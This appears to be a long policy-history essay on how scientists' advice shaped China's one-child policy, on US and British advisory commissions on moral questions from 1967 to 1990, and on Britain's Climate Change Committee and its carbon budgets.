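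Chinese demography was only just recovering. At the first national conference in November 1978, the organiser, Liu Zheng, let Li Guangyuan listen but not take part as a delegate, because Liu could not see what an engineer had to do with population theory. At the second conference, in Chengdu in December 1979, Li won over the whole hall. Liang, who was there, remembers him announcing that a computer could print a forecast for the next hundred years in under an hour. The head of the government's birth planning office watched from the platform, visibly delighted. Liang argued in key meetings that many rural families would find having only one child unthinkable, but he lost.

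On 14 February 1980 the main Beijing newspapers reported the projections, and on 7 March Song, Tian, Li and a fourth colleague wrote about them in the *People's Daily*. The party's Secretariat then had its General Office hold meetings on population. Tian drafted the report to the Secretariat and says it argued for one child per couple, listed the problems this might cause and proposed remedies. On 7 September Premier Hua Guofeng told the National People's Congress that China had to keep its population below 1.2 billion in 2000 by promoting one child per couple almost everywhere. On 25 September the Central Committee published an Open Letter encouraging, but not requiring, party and Youth League members to have only one child. Local officials nevertheless enforced the limit on everyone, and Liang notes that the party leadership never corrected them.

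### Who persuaded whom

Told in that order, the story seems to show that scientists changed their rulers' minds, and Greenhalgh argues that they did. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she describes how Song used the prestige and resources of defence science to redefine the population problem and convince the leaders that one child for nearly everyone was "the only way out". According to *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010), an important patron of Song's was Qian Xuesen, whom Mao had trusted on scientific matters. After the chaos of Mao's last years, the leaders were also eager to show that they made decisions scientifically.

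The main evidence against her is Liang's chronology. In February 1978 Hua set a target of cutting annual population growth below 1 per cent within three years. Vice Premier Chen Muhua, who was in charge of birth planning, needed a way to meet it. By October a party document was urging couples to have "ideally one, at most two" children. In January 1979 Chen's officials called for financial penalties for second births, and that year they began counting couples who had signed up for a single child. On 2 February 1980, twelve days before the newspapers reported Song's work, Chen said that 95 per cent of urban couples and 90 per cent of rural ones would have to stop at one. Qian and another scholar wrote to Chen that same month recommending Song's work, and Liang infers that she had not noticed it before then.

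Liang is not neutral, since he lost the argument to Song's group. But most of his dates come from party documents and newspapers, and Whyte, Wang and Cai agree that the leaders were considering a one-child limit in 1978 and that Song gave them a scientific-sounding justification. The critics have a much stronger case about the choice of one child as the goal, and the leaders used science mainly to legitimate that choice.

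Greenhalgh's account better explains why the limit became so strict. The policy was still unsettled in 1979. That spring, Liu Zheng and two colleagues had proposed encouraging one child, forbidding a third and leaving second births alone. Chen dropped the words "at most two" in a speech on 18 December 1979. Li impressed the head of Chen's office at Chengdu that same month, so Chen may have heard of the projections earlier than the letters suggest. Yi Fuxian, a scientist who later campaigned against the policy, wrote in the Taipei Times (2026) that senior leaders were sceptical of the proposal and decided to implement it only after Song and Tian's warning. A forecast of four billion people would have made any compromise look reckless. The records of the leaders' discussions are still incomplete, so it is hard to say more.

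The leaders' target of at most 1.2 billion people in 2000 did not require the one-child policy. Liang reports that projections from the 1982 census, including Song's, put the population in 2000 at only 1.06 billion if every couple stopped at one child. The target would therefore have allowed every rural family two children. An adviser who wanted to help the leaders meet it with the least harm would have told them this.

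### Two children in Yicheng

In 1984 Liang proposed letting couples have two children if they married late and waited several years between births. Late births lengthen the gap between generations, which slows population growth even when everyone has two children. The next year he persuaded the government of Shanxi province to try the plan in Yicheng, a mostly rural county.

The rules were strict. *Too early or too late* (Qin and Wang, 2017) reports that rural couples had to marry three years later than the legal minimum age, and that a woman could have her first child at 24 and her second at 30. She needed a permit for the second and had to accept sterilisation afterwards. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese county reins in birth-rate* reported that couples who had their second child too early were fined about a fifth of their yearly income for each year they were early. Liang later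 told Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades* that he would rather abolish compulsory family planning. If he already thought so in 1984, he was following Morus's advice to make a bad policy a little less bad.

The fear was that people who broke a strict rule would break a looser one too, and the population would surge. Yicheng's birth rate was already well below the provincial average, so comparing it with its neighbours would make the trial look more successful than it was. Qin and Wang instead built a "synthetic Yicheng", a weighted average of five other districts in Shanxi whose birth rates had closely matched Yicheng's from 1972 to 1984. They found no significant difference between the two birth rates from 1985 to 1990. Yicheng had 2.35 more births per 1,000 people than the synthetic version in 2000 and 1.97 more in 2010. In a county of 310,000 people, two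 per 1,000 is about 620 extra births a year. Qin and Wang think this is an overestimate, because their comparison districts were more urban than Yicheng and would probably have had fewer births anyway.

The lack of a difference in the 1980s is weaker evidence than the later results, because officials enforced both policies loosely then. In the trial's first decade, more than half of Yicheng's second children were born without a permit. China Daily (2013) reported that more than 10,000 rural families in Yicheng had given up their right to a second child. The trial seems to have shown that many rural people no longer wanted large families, and that the government could have kept population growth slow with much less force.

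### The costs

In 1983 Chinese doctors carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, and fitted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. Fertility still did not fall much. It dropped in 1980, rebounded and then fluctuated for most of the decade, partly because a new marriage law let couples marry younger. From 1984 most rural areas allowed a second child if the first was a girl. Enforcement tightened again around 1990, when officials who missed their birth targets could lose promotion however well they did the rest of their job. Yi describes a 1991 campaign in Shandong province, the "Hundred Childless Days", in which officials rounded up pregnant women for forced abortions and induced labour.

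Couples who wanted a son and could have only one child, or perhaps two, had a strong reason to abort girls. Hot Air's *China rethinking one-child policy?* (2010) reposted a newspaper report that gave a ratio of 118 boys born for every 100 girls nationally and 106 in Yicheng county, which is about the natural ratio. One county's figure in a press report is weak evidence that the limit caused the difference, though the difference is in the expected direction.

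In 1982, Keyfitz foresaw the harm that an ageing population would cause. China's population has been shrinking since 2022, and Scientific American's *China's Population Could Shrink to Half by 2100* cites a United Nations projection of 770 million people at the end of the century. That is close to the number Song called optimal, but many commentators now describe it as a looming crisis. Whether it looks like success or disaster depends on how one weighs resources per person against having enough workers to support the old.

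### How many births did it prevent?

Chinese officials credited the policy with preventing 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai traced the number to a study for the birth planning commission in the late 1990s. Its researchers drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 and 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the difference between projected and actual births as births prevented, for a total of 338 million since 1970. Officials later raised the total to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the steep decline of the 1970s.

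The line projected a birth rate of 28.4 per 1,000 people for 1998, when the actual rate was 15.6. In 16 countries whose birth rates had resembled China's in 1970, the average had fallen to 22.0 by 1998 without compulsory limits. Using those countries as the comparison halves the gap. The true effect was probably smaller still, because China's economy grew faster than theirs and birth rates usually fall as people become richer and better educated. Whyte, Wang and Cai call the 400 million figure "entirely bogus". Its defenders have since produced new projections that support it, but these also depend on a guess about how many children people would have had if the government had not intervened. Some evidence on that question comes from Yicheng, and it supports the critics.

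### Thirty-five years to repeal

The party leadership began to doubt the policy almost at once. In September 1981 the Secretariat considered allowing a second child either to all rural couples or only to those whose first child was a girl. That December it consulted the provincial party secretaries, none of whom wanted to relax the limit. In 1982 the leadership settled for a document that allowed rural couples with "practical difficulties" to have a second child. The phrase was meant to cover families with one daughter, but the birth planning commission had preferred vague wording, and many local governments used that vagueness to refuse nearly everyone. Liang estimates that the exception took about ten years to reach the whole country.

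By 2000 fertility was too low to replace the population. That year's census implied a rate of 1.22 children per woman, but the government revised it to 1.8. In 2004 Peng Peiyun, who had run the birth planning commission for ten years, submitted a proposal from official demographers for a gradual move to a two-child policy. According to Yi, even these reformers assumed a rate of 1.6 and warned that immediately allowing everyone two children would push the population past 1.6 billion. Yi had predicted that it would peak below 1.4 billion without any controls, and the authorities banned his book. In 2012 the Peking University demographer Zeng Yi called for allowing everyone two children while encouraging later births, and argued that this would not let the population get out of control (Zeng (2012), in *建议尽快实行“普遍允许二孩与提倡适当晚育”政策*).

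Other experts still forecast a surge. Yi says that 17 official demographers expected fertility to exceed 4.4 if every couple could have two children. Qin and Wang cite a published forecast that fertility would reach 3.0, with almost 20 million extra births in the first year, and another of at most 6 million extra births. In November 2013 the government partly relaxed the policy, allowing two children to couples in which one partner was an only child. It announced a two-child limit for everyone on 29 October 2015. The surge did not happen, and Yi puts fertility in 2025 at about 0.9. His own forecast, 1.47 for 2023, was also too high.

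Wang, Cai and Gu, in Brookings' *Population, Policy, and Politics*, ask why China kept a policy whose harms were so widely acknowledged. The Open Letter had suggested that a different policy might be possible in thirty years. Part of the answer is that the commission that enforced the limit also supplied much of the evidence about whether China still needed it. In 2007 its spokesman said that a fertility rate of 1.2 would make family planning policies unnecessary. The government merged the commission into the health ministry in March 2013 and relaxed the limit eight months later. The timing fits this explanation, although Yi says the merged body kept trying to suppress his work.

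Self-interest only partly explains why officials disbelieved the low birth figures, because there were also good reasons to doubt them. Parents hid children to avoid fines, and local officials hid them to meet their targets. Liang calculated that by 2000 China had at least 160 million more people than the rules would have allowed. A careful demographer could therefore believe that the census had missed many births. Yi notes that Indian voters removed Indira Gandhi's government in 1977, two years after it imposed coercive family planning, and the policy soon ended. Chinese families could resist only by having children and hiding them, which gave officials a reason to disbelieve the figures that would have justified repeal.

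## Commissions on moral questions in the United States and Britain, 1967–1990

China's birth planning commission both advised the government on a policy and enforced it. Democracies often try to avoid that conflict by appointing temporary commissions of outside members, who study a question, recommend action and then disband. Between 1967 and 1990, American and British leaders gave such commissions some of the most divisive moral questions of the time. American presidents rejected the advice of three commissions, on racial disorder, obscenity and marijuana. By contrast, an American commission on medical experiments and a British committee on human embryos shaped rules that are still in force.

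A leader may appoint a commission without wanting its advice. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995), a review of how Americans deliberate about medical ethics, lists 19 functions such bodies can serve. They include recommending laws, but also acting as a lightning rod for public concern, sanctioning delay, and dignifying and legitimising official action.

### The Kerner Commission on racial disorder

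In July 1967, after riots in Newark and Detroit had killed dozens of people, President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission of eleven people, led by Otto Kerner, the governor of Illinois. He asked them what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Most of them were moderate politicians or officials.

The commission's staff studied disorders in 23 cities and interviewed more than a thousand people. They found no sign of the conspiracy that Johnson suspected. The typical rioter was a young man who had lived in the city all his life and was slightly better educated than neighbours who had not taken part. Black residents complained most often about the police, unemployment and poor housing.

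The Kerner Commission reported at the end of February 1968. "White society is deeply implicated in the ghetto," its members wrote, and they warned that the country was becoming two societies, separate and unequal. They asked for two million new jobs within three years, six million decent homes within five, national standards for welfare payments and a ban on racial discrimination in housing. They did not say what this would cost. Some of the commission's social scientists had wanted a more radical report. In November 1967 they had drafted an analysis that treated some of the riots as political protest, but the commission's managers rejected it.

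Johnson cancelled the ceremony at which he was to receive the report and refused to sign letters thanking the members. He shared most of their aims, but he was paying for the war in Vietnam and did not think Congress would vote the money. He was also hurt; according to *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama 2011), the members embarrassed him by implying that his own social programmes were not working.

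The report sold more than two million copies, but Tama finds that it produced no significant change in policy. Two housing measures that Congress passed later in 1968 are weak exceptions, because Johnson had already proposed both. In April, a week after the murder of Martin Luther King, Congress banned discrimination in most housing, which Johnson had been asking it to do since 1966. In August it set a goal of six million subsidised homes over ten years, which he had proposed a few days before the commission reported. Richard Nixon had complained that the commission blamed everybody for the riots except the rioters, and he won the presidency that November.

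### The Lockhart Commission on obscenity

Congress created the Commission on Obscenity and Pornography in October 1967. According to *The Obscenity Commission Report*, a law review note, Congress wanted to know how obscenity affected the public, especially minors, and whether it was related to crime. It also wanted proposals for regulating the trade without interfering with constitutional rights. Johnson appointed 18 members, and William Lockhart, a law school dean, became chairman. Nixon later filled one vacancy with Charles Keating, the founder of Citizens for Decent Literature, according to the Nixon Library's *FG 95 (Commission on Obscenity and Pornography)*.

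The commission paid for surveys and experiments, which hardly anyone had tried on this subject before. In one experiment, young men spent 90 minutes a day with pornography for three weeks and steadily lost interest in it. Other researchers found that reported sex crimes in Copenhagen had fallen as Denmark relaxed its laws, and that convicted sex offenders had generally seen less pornography in adolescence than other men. These studies could not rule out harm that took many years to appear. But the members had asked whether explicit material played a significant role in causing crime or delinquency, and in September 1970 they reported that researchers had found no evidence that it did.

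A majority therefore recommended repealing the laws against selling sexual material to consenting adults. They wanted to keep limits on selling explicit pictures to young people and on displaying them in public, and proposed a "massive" programme of sex education. Gillman, Graber and Whittington write in *The President's Commission on Obscenity and Pornography* that most members favoured stricter regulation until their year of study changed their minds.

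The study did not change politicians' minds. The Senate condemned its conclusions by 60 votes to 5. On 24 October 1970, ten days before the midterm elections, Nixon called them "morally bankrupt" in his *Statement About the Report of the Commission on Obscenity and Pornography* (1970) and promised no relaxation while he was in the White House. He cited no research, but argued that if filthy books did no lasting harm to a man's character, great books could not ennoble it, which he thought "10 minutes of common sense" disproved. Lockhart told The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, that the president's advisers had led him to repeat "tired arguments" based on guesses and fears (*Nixon's Rejection Of Porno Report Draws Criticism* (1970)). NCTE (1970), the national association of English teachers, passed a resolution deploring attacks by the president, the vice president and members of Congress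 that had begun before the full report was known.

Nixon's argument was better than his critics allowed, because the commission had not fully answered it. Many people feared that pornography would damage the country's moral climate. The members took this to mean that it might confuse people's morals and so lead to antisocial behaviour, and they replied that they had found no evidence of this. But someone can think a culture is worse for being full of pornography even if nobody commits a crime as a result, and no survey can settle that. The members also made a moral argument, that adults should choose what they read unless there is a clear threat of harm, but they relied mainly on the research. A reader who did not share their view of freedom therefore had little reason to accept the proposal.

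In 1973 the Supreme Court gave states more room to ban obscene material. The next year it upheld, by five votes to four, the conviction of a man who had mailed advertisements for an illustrated edition of the commission's report. EBSCO's *President's Commission on Obscenity and Pornography* (2023) notes that feminists later criticised the commission for how it dealt with the portrayal of women, a harm that its studies of crime were not designed to detect. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Too Much Sex! President Nixon Denounces Obscenity Commission Report* points out that a 1986 commission under Attorney General Edwin Meese reached conclusions much closer to those of the administration that appointed it. Pornography for adults became easy to obtain, but more because of video recorders and the internet than because legislatures took Lockhart's advice.

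### The Shafer Commission on marijuana

In 1970 Congress placed marijuana in the most restricted class of drugs and set up a commission to study it. Officials had described the classification as provisional until the commission reported. Nixon chose nine of the 13 members himself, so he could not easily dismiss this commission as a holdover from Johnson. The other four members came from Congress. The chairman, Raymond Shafer, was a former prosecutor and Republican governor of Pennsylvania.

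The members held hearings, commissioned more than 50 studies and ran a national survey, from which they estimated that 24 million Americans had tried marijuana. They found little proven danger in occasional use and no good evidence that the drug caused violent crime. In March 1972 they recommended that possessing marijuana for personal use or giving away small amounts should no longer be an offence. Growing it or selling it for profit would remain a crime. They hoped people would use less of it but thought arresting users did more harm than the drug did.

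On 1 May 1971, almost eleven months before the report, Nixon told reporters that he would not follow the commission if it recommended legalisation. That September, in a taped Oval Office conversation, he warned Shafer that the commission would look bad if it contradicted what Congress and the country felt. After the report appeared, he repeated that he opposed legalising the sale, possession or use of marijuana.

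The commission's advice had most of its influence on state legislatures, which had not requested it. Oregon removed criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of marijuana in 1973, and ten other states had reduced theirs by 1978. President Jimmy Carter asked Congress in 1977 to end federal criminal penalties for possessing up to an ounce, but Congress did not agree.

### The National Commission and the duty to respond

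In 1972 a reporter revealed that the US Public Health Service had left about 400 Black men in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for forty years to study the disease. Senator Walter Mondale, worried about heart transplants and other new treatments, had been proposing a commission on medical ethics since 1968 without success. The Institute of Medicine concludes that the scandal, not worry about new technology, persuaded Congress to act.

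The resulting law was U.S. Congress' *National Research Act* (1974). It created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, with eleven members, exactly five of whom had to have done research on human subjects. Scientists were therefore well represented but could not outvote everyone else. The law also contained a duty to respond, meaning a legal rule that a government must either accept advice or publish its reasons for refusing. The duty fell on the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare and worked in steps:

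1. Within 60 days of receiving a recommendation, the Secretary had to publish it in the government's official journal and invite comments.
2. Within another 180 days, the Secretary had to decide whether the proposed action was an appropriate way to protect research subjects.
3. A Secretary who refused had to publish the decision with "an adequate statement of the reasons". One who accepted had to act as quickly as was feasible.

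The Secretary could still disagree, but under the rule could no longer quietly ignore the report, and had to give any reasons for refusing in public, where critics could attack them. The law named no penalty for a Secretary who did nothing.

Another clause probably had more force. It barred the department from conducting or funding research on living fetuses, except to help a fetus survive, until the commission had made its recommendations on fetal research, which were due within four months. Scientists and officials who wanted the research to resume therefore needed the commission to make recommendations, whatever they were.

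The commission started with fetal research, a very hard subject two years after the Supreme Court had established a right to abortion. *Bioethics Commissions* (Gray 1995) describes how the members managed it. The chairman, Kenneth Ryan, headed obstetrics at Harvard Medical School, and another member, the law professor David Louisell, strongly opposed abortion. They met in public for two days every month and had dinner together on the Friday night. Working under time pressure, they got used to taking each other's views seriously and looking for common ground. They also asked their executive director to resign because he was an official of the National Institutes of Health, whose research they were supposed to judge.

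The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for the commission, later recalled that members often agreed on a particular case and then gave different reasons. They worked out rules for research on fetuses, prisoners and children before they finished stating the principles behind them. The Belmont Report of 1978 gives three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to choose for themselves and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means avoiding harm and trying to do good. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. In practice these became requirements for informed consent, for weighing risks against benefits, and for not choosing subjects merely because they are poor or confined.

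The department quickly turned the fetal research recommendations of May 1975 into draft regulations, and the commission's main ideas became the basis of rules that now cover research across the federal government. The Institute of Medicine says that the department's own need for regulations mattered at least as much as its duty to respond. It also reports that the department did not respond to the commission's 1978 report on people in mental institutions, although the same duty applied.

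### The Warnock Committee and the 14-day limit

In 1978, doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which egg and sperm are combined in a laboratory. IVF often produces more embryos than a patient needs, and scientists wanted to study the rest. In 1982 the British government asked a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend a policy. According to *Human embryo research*, an account by the law firm Bristows, the committee faced utilitarian arguments for research, fears about "unscrupulous scientists", and moral claims that the law should give embryos special protection.

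The members never agreed on what an embryo is. They thought the question of when a person's life begins mixed facts with moral judgments, so they declined to answer it and asked instead how it was right to treat an embryo. People with incompatible theories could negotiate about that. Most could accept, without relying on any particular doctrine, that an embryo deserves some protection in law, though less than a child.

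The committee then had to set a time limit on embryo research. The British Medical Association had suggested 14 days after fertilisation, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. Some groups wanted to stop at about a week, when an embryo would normally begin to implant in the womb. The committee chose 14 days, just before the primitive streak appears. The streak is a line of cells that marks where the body will form, and its appearance is roughly the last point at which one embryo can become twins. Members could accept the limit whether they cared about individuality or suffering, because at that stage there was not yet a single individual and there were no nerves.

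Because embryos develop at different speeds, the committee set a limit in days rather than relying on the primitive streak alone. Warnock wanted a rule that inspectors could enforce, and she explained that "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. She conceded that the exact number was arbitrary but denied that the committee had chosen it at random.

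The committee was divided when it reported in July 1984. Three members opposed all research on embryos. Four more opposed creating embryos for research, so the proposal to allow it had a majority of only nine to seven. To reassure doubters, the committee proposed a licensing authority that would approve every project, and criminal penalties for anyone who broke the limit.

In February 1985 members of the House of Commons nevertheless voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, and its opponents stopped it only by using up the available time. The government then put off legislating and consulted the public. In 1987 it announced that its own bill would contain two alternative clauses, one permitting research and one forbidding it, and that members would choose between them in a free vote, without instructions from their parties. Researchers used the delay to campaign.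 In April 1990, days before the vote, a London team that included Robert Winston reported the first pregnancies from embryos screened to avoid inherited disease. The Commons backed research by 364 to 193, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made the 14-day limit law.

For decades the 14-day limit restricted nobody, because until recently no one could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days (Greely 2022, *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*). Several laboratories have now reached 12 or 13 days, and scientists have begun asking for a longer limit. In 2024 the HFEA, the regulator that the Act created, recommended extending it to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, recommended a maximum of 30 days, with a separate enforceable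 limit for each project that goes beyond 14.

The law still requires researchers to stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever is earlier. In a Lords debate in June 2026, the government's spokeswoman, Baroness Blake, said that ministers recognised the need to update the Act but could not do so in the current session because the legislative programme was full (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

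### The same limit in the United States

In the United States, the National Commission recommended a permanent panel to review difficult research, and in 1977 the department appointed an Ethics Advisory Board of 14 members. In May 1979, five years before Warnock proposed the same limit, the board advised that research on embryos could be acceptable within 14 days of fertilisation.

According to the Institute of Medicine, the Secretary who had appointed the board had left, and his successor, Patricia Harris, had little interest in the subject. Neither she nor any later Secretary officially accepted or rejected the board's advice. In 1980 the department closed the board and gave its money to a new presidential commission on medical ethics. But department rules still required the board to review any IVF research before the government could fund it, so closing the board blocked funding. *Bioethics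 Committees and Commissions* describes a moratorium of about fifteen years. Nobody in authority had weighed the board's arguments and decided to impose one.

The comparison is useful because the commissions in both countries considered the same subject and recommended the same limit. Abortion politics and systems of government differed a good deal between the two countries, so this is not a controlled experiment. It does show that a well-argued compromise can succeed in one country and lapse in another.

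### Why some advice became law

The table compares the six bodies on the features most likely to explain their results.

| Body | Public controversy | Leaders' position beforehand | Duty to respond | Main cost of accepting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerner | Very high | Johnson had his own programmes | No | Huge new spending | Rejected |
| Lockhart | High | Nixon opposed | No | Offending voters | Rejected |
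| Shafer | High | Nixon publicly opposed | No | Nixon reversing himself | Rejected, though some states acted |
| National Commission | High on fetal research | Department wanted rules | Yes | More paperwork for scientists | Mostly adopted |
| Ethics Advisory Board | High | Little interest | No | A quarrel over abortion | Never answered |
| Warnock | High | Government neutral | No | Almost nothing at the time | Law after six years |

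Public controversy was high in every case, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. The direction of public feeling mattered more. After Tuskegee, hardly any politician wanted to defend experiments on people who had not consented, while a senator in 1970 had little to gain from defending pornography. Controversy can also stop a commission from working if politicians control its membership. In 1985 Congress authorised another ethics committee, and the lawmakers in charge took 30 months to agree on its 14 members, mostly because of disputes over abortion. One member died before the first meeting. The lawmakers could not agree on a replacement or on a new chairman of their own board, and the committee met twice and never issued a report.

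A broad mandate also seems to be a weak explanation. The Kerner Commission asked for changes to employment, housing, welfare and policing at once, but its difficulty was probably the cost of these proposals rather than their range. The Lockhart and Shafer commissions had narrow subjects and fared no better. The presidential commission that replaced the Ethics Advisory Board had a very broad mandate, covering almost every current question in medical ethics except abortion, and Gray judges that its most successful report was one on dying patients, which it had taken up on its own initiative.

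The duty to respond helped the National Commission, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Warnock succeeded without it, and the department ignored the duty when it did not want to act. Such a duty would not have helped Lockhart or Shafer much, since Nixon was willing to say publicly why he disagreed. It is most useful for advice that a government would otherwise ignore. If it had applied to the Ethics Advisory Board, Harris would at least have had to give a reason for refusing, which others could have disputed. The effect of government inaction may matter more than the duty to reply. Inaction would have prolonged a ban in 1975, when the department wanted to end it, and did prolong one in 1980, when the people in charge were content to leave it in place.

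Moderation explains part of the pattern. Warnock's limit forbade experiments that nobody could yet do, and the National Commission built on ethical reviews that the Public Health Service had required since 1966. The Lockhart commission, by contrast, asked for the repeal of a whole class of laws. The Shafer report is harder to explain this way. The commission recommended keeping the ban on selling marijuana and did not approve of using it, and Nixon had chosen most of the members. A president looking for a compromise could have accepted the report's proposals.

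The remaining explanation, Nixon's public commitment, fits the marijuana case best. All three rejected commissions reported to presidents with settled positions. Johnson was committed to his own programmes and budget, and Nixon to fighting drugs and obscenity. British ministers let members of Parliament decide, so no leader had to admit a mistake. But Harris had no known position to defend, and the Ethics Advisory Board's advice still had no effect. Advice seems to succeed only when a government has not made up its mind but needs to make a decision.

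Six cases cannot establish this. A leader's commitment may partly reflect public opinion, because leaders usually take firm positions where they expect voters to reward them. Nixon's warning to Shafer about what the country felt suggests he was considering public opinion as well as the drug. Tama, who studied more than 50 commissions on national security, stresses the importance of a crisis and a unanimous report. The Kerner Commission had both, so these are not enough when the advice is very expensive to carry out.

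### Better decisions or acceptable ones

Gray warns against treating the adoption of a commission's recommendations as proof of their quality. People may disagree about whether a commission succeeded because some judge its reasoning and others its influence. His example is the presidential commission's 1981 report on defining death, which recommended that the law recognise death when the whole brain has stopped working. The report influenced laws in many states, but some philosophers found its argument unsatisfactory.

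The National Commission has the best claim to have improved decisions as well as won acceptance. The Public Health Service already said it required ethical review while its own doctors were still observing untreated men at Tuskegee. The new rules brought the government's conduct closer to its declared values, and later judgments of them have also been favourable. But the Belmont principles were easy to accept partly because they do not settle hard conflicts. For example, a small child cannot consent to an experiment that might help other children. Respect for persons seems to count against the experiment and beneficence in favour of it, and the principles do not rank one above the other.

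It is much harder to show that Warnock's limit was better than the alternatives. Someone who believes an embryo is a person would say the Act permits killing for the first two weeks, while someone who believes it has no moral standing would say the limit obstructs useful medicine. The committee found a rule that most people between these positions could accept, but that does not show that any of them were right. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics, asks whether the limit was ever a moral constraint or only a symbol of what the public would accept, given that scientists sought to extend it once they could reach it. She also objects that the public hears about the benefits of longer research from the scientists who would gain most directly from it.

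Even so, the limit has merits. It gave scientists legal certainty and the public a regulator, and Britain has kept it for 36 years. The government also set it before the technology arrived. The Institute of Medicine decided that anticipating the ethical problems of undiscovered technologies was impractical, because most past dilemmas would have been impossible to predict. Embryo culture was an exception, since it was clear in 1984 that scientists would try to keep embryos alive for longer. Agreement was easier then because no laboratory had to stop an experiment already under way.

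The rejected advice was not obviously worse than the advice that became law. Many states have since gone well beyond what Shafer proposed, and later opinion on marijuana is closer to the commission's view than to Nixon's. This is only weak evidence that Shafer was right in 1972, because opinion also changed for reasons largely unrelated to his evidence. Nobody can say whether the two million jobs Kerner proposed would have prevented later riots, because no government carried out the proposal.

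Advisers who want a government to act have a reason to propose what it can easily accept. That is not always a fault. Charles V had to withdraw part of his New Laws because they demanded more than the colonists would obey, whereas British scientists obeyed Warnock's limit from the start. But the limit did not prevent any research they could do at the time. If Parliament takes up the Nuffield proposal, it will have to decide for the first time whether to keep a limit that prevents feasible research.

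## Britain's Climate Change Committee and other official advisers on the long run

Warnock's 14-day limit barely restricted British scientists at first. Limits on carbon dioxide are harder to accept, because the costs start almost at once and much of the benefit goes to people not yet born. American scientists warned their president about carbon dioxide in 1965, but he had no duty to reply. In 2008 Britain passed a law that requires ministers to answer such advice every year.

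### The warning of 1965

In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson released a report on pollution by his science advisers. The oceanographer Roger Revelle and four colleagues wrote its appendix on carbon dioxide, which Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* calls the first official warning from scientists to policy-makers. Johnson had already told Congress in February that people were changing the atmosphere worldwide by burning fossil fuels.

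The appendix, part of the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), used new measurements from Hawaii and the South Pole. They showed that carbon dioxide in the air had risen by 1.36 per cent in five years, and that about half of what people produced by burning fuel was staying there. Revelle's panel projected that if the world kept burning fuel at the 1959 rate, by 2000 it would have released carbon dioxide equal to 28 per cent of the amount in the atmosphere in 1950. If fuel use grew by 5 per cent a year, the figure would be close to 60 per cent. With half of this staying in the air, atmospheric carbon dioxide would rise by 14 to 30 per cent. The panel settled on 25 per cent and calculated that this could warm the earth's surface by 0.6°C to 4°C.

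The forecast was good. The Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015) puts the actual rise by 2000 at 15.5 per cent, near the bottom of the forecast range, but that is measured from 1965. The panel measured from the nineteenth century, and from then the rise was nearly 30 per cent.

The scientists' advice was much weaker than their forecast. In their conclusions, they asked for more measurements, better computer models, and research on cooling the earth by spreading reflective particles over the oceans, which they thought might cost about $500 million a year. They did not suggest burning less fuel. According to Climate Files' *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, the main report proposed special taxes on polluters, but Revelle's panel did not take up the idea.

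Johnson asked his departments to consider the recommendations and report back. Measurements continued and the models improved. Richard Nixon abolished the advisory committee in 1973, and the United States has never put a legal limit on its total emissions. Johnson had no duty to respond to the advice, but such a duty would probably have changed little in 1965. He could have met it by paying for more research, because the scientists had not told him how far emissions should fall, or by when.

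### How the Climate Change Act works

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 set a numerical emissions target for 2050 and required the government to work towards it through carbon budgets, which limit the greenhouse gases the country may emit in each five-year period. The Act also created the Climate Change Committee, a permanent body of independent experts.

The Committee recommends a level for each budget. The minister can propose a different level but must publish reasons for the difference, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the budget. This happens about 12 years before the budget begins. The Committee also reports to Parliament on progress each summer, and the government must reply, normally by mid-October. Congress created a similar duty to respond to advice on medical experiments in 1974, but the British duty recurs every year. The UK government's reply to the 2025 report included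 about 110 pages of tables of responses from its departments.

The Act also gives campaigners grounds to challenge the government in court. The High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting the carbon budgets were unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones.

The emissions target is the clearest sign that ministers heeded the Committee. The original bill required a cut of 60 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050. In October 2008 the interim Committee advised 80 per cent, and the government changed the bill within weeks. The advice included a moral judgment. The Committee took a safe level of world emissions in 2050, divided it by the expected world population, and concluded that Britain could not fairly claim much more than an equal share per person. Campaigners had also been asking for 80 per cent, so the Committee was not the only influence. In 2019 the Committee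 advised a net zero target, meaning that the country would remove as much greenhouse gas as it emitted, and Parliament adopted it within two months.

### Seven budgets

The table gives the budgets in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect. The legislated levels and the results of the first three budgets come from the UK government's *Carbon Budgets*. For those three, the Committee had proposed a 34 per cent cut by 2020, or 42 per cent if countries agreed a global climate deal, and ministers chose the 34 per cent cut.

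| Budget | Level advised | Level legislated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2008–12 | Path to a 34% cut by 2020 | 3,018 | Met, 1% below the limit |
| Second, 2013–17 | Same path | 2,782 | Met, 14% below |
| Third, 2018–22 | Same path | 2,544 | Met, 15% below |
| Fourth, 2023–27 | 1,950 | 1,950 | Well on track |
| Fifth, 2028–32 | 1,765 with international shipping, 1,725 without | 1,725 | Credible policies in place |
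| Sixth, 2033–37 | 965 | 965 | About three-fifths of the cuts have fairly sound plans |
| Seventh, 2038–42 | 535 | 535 | Delivery plan to follow |

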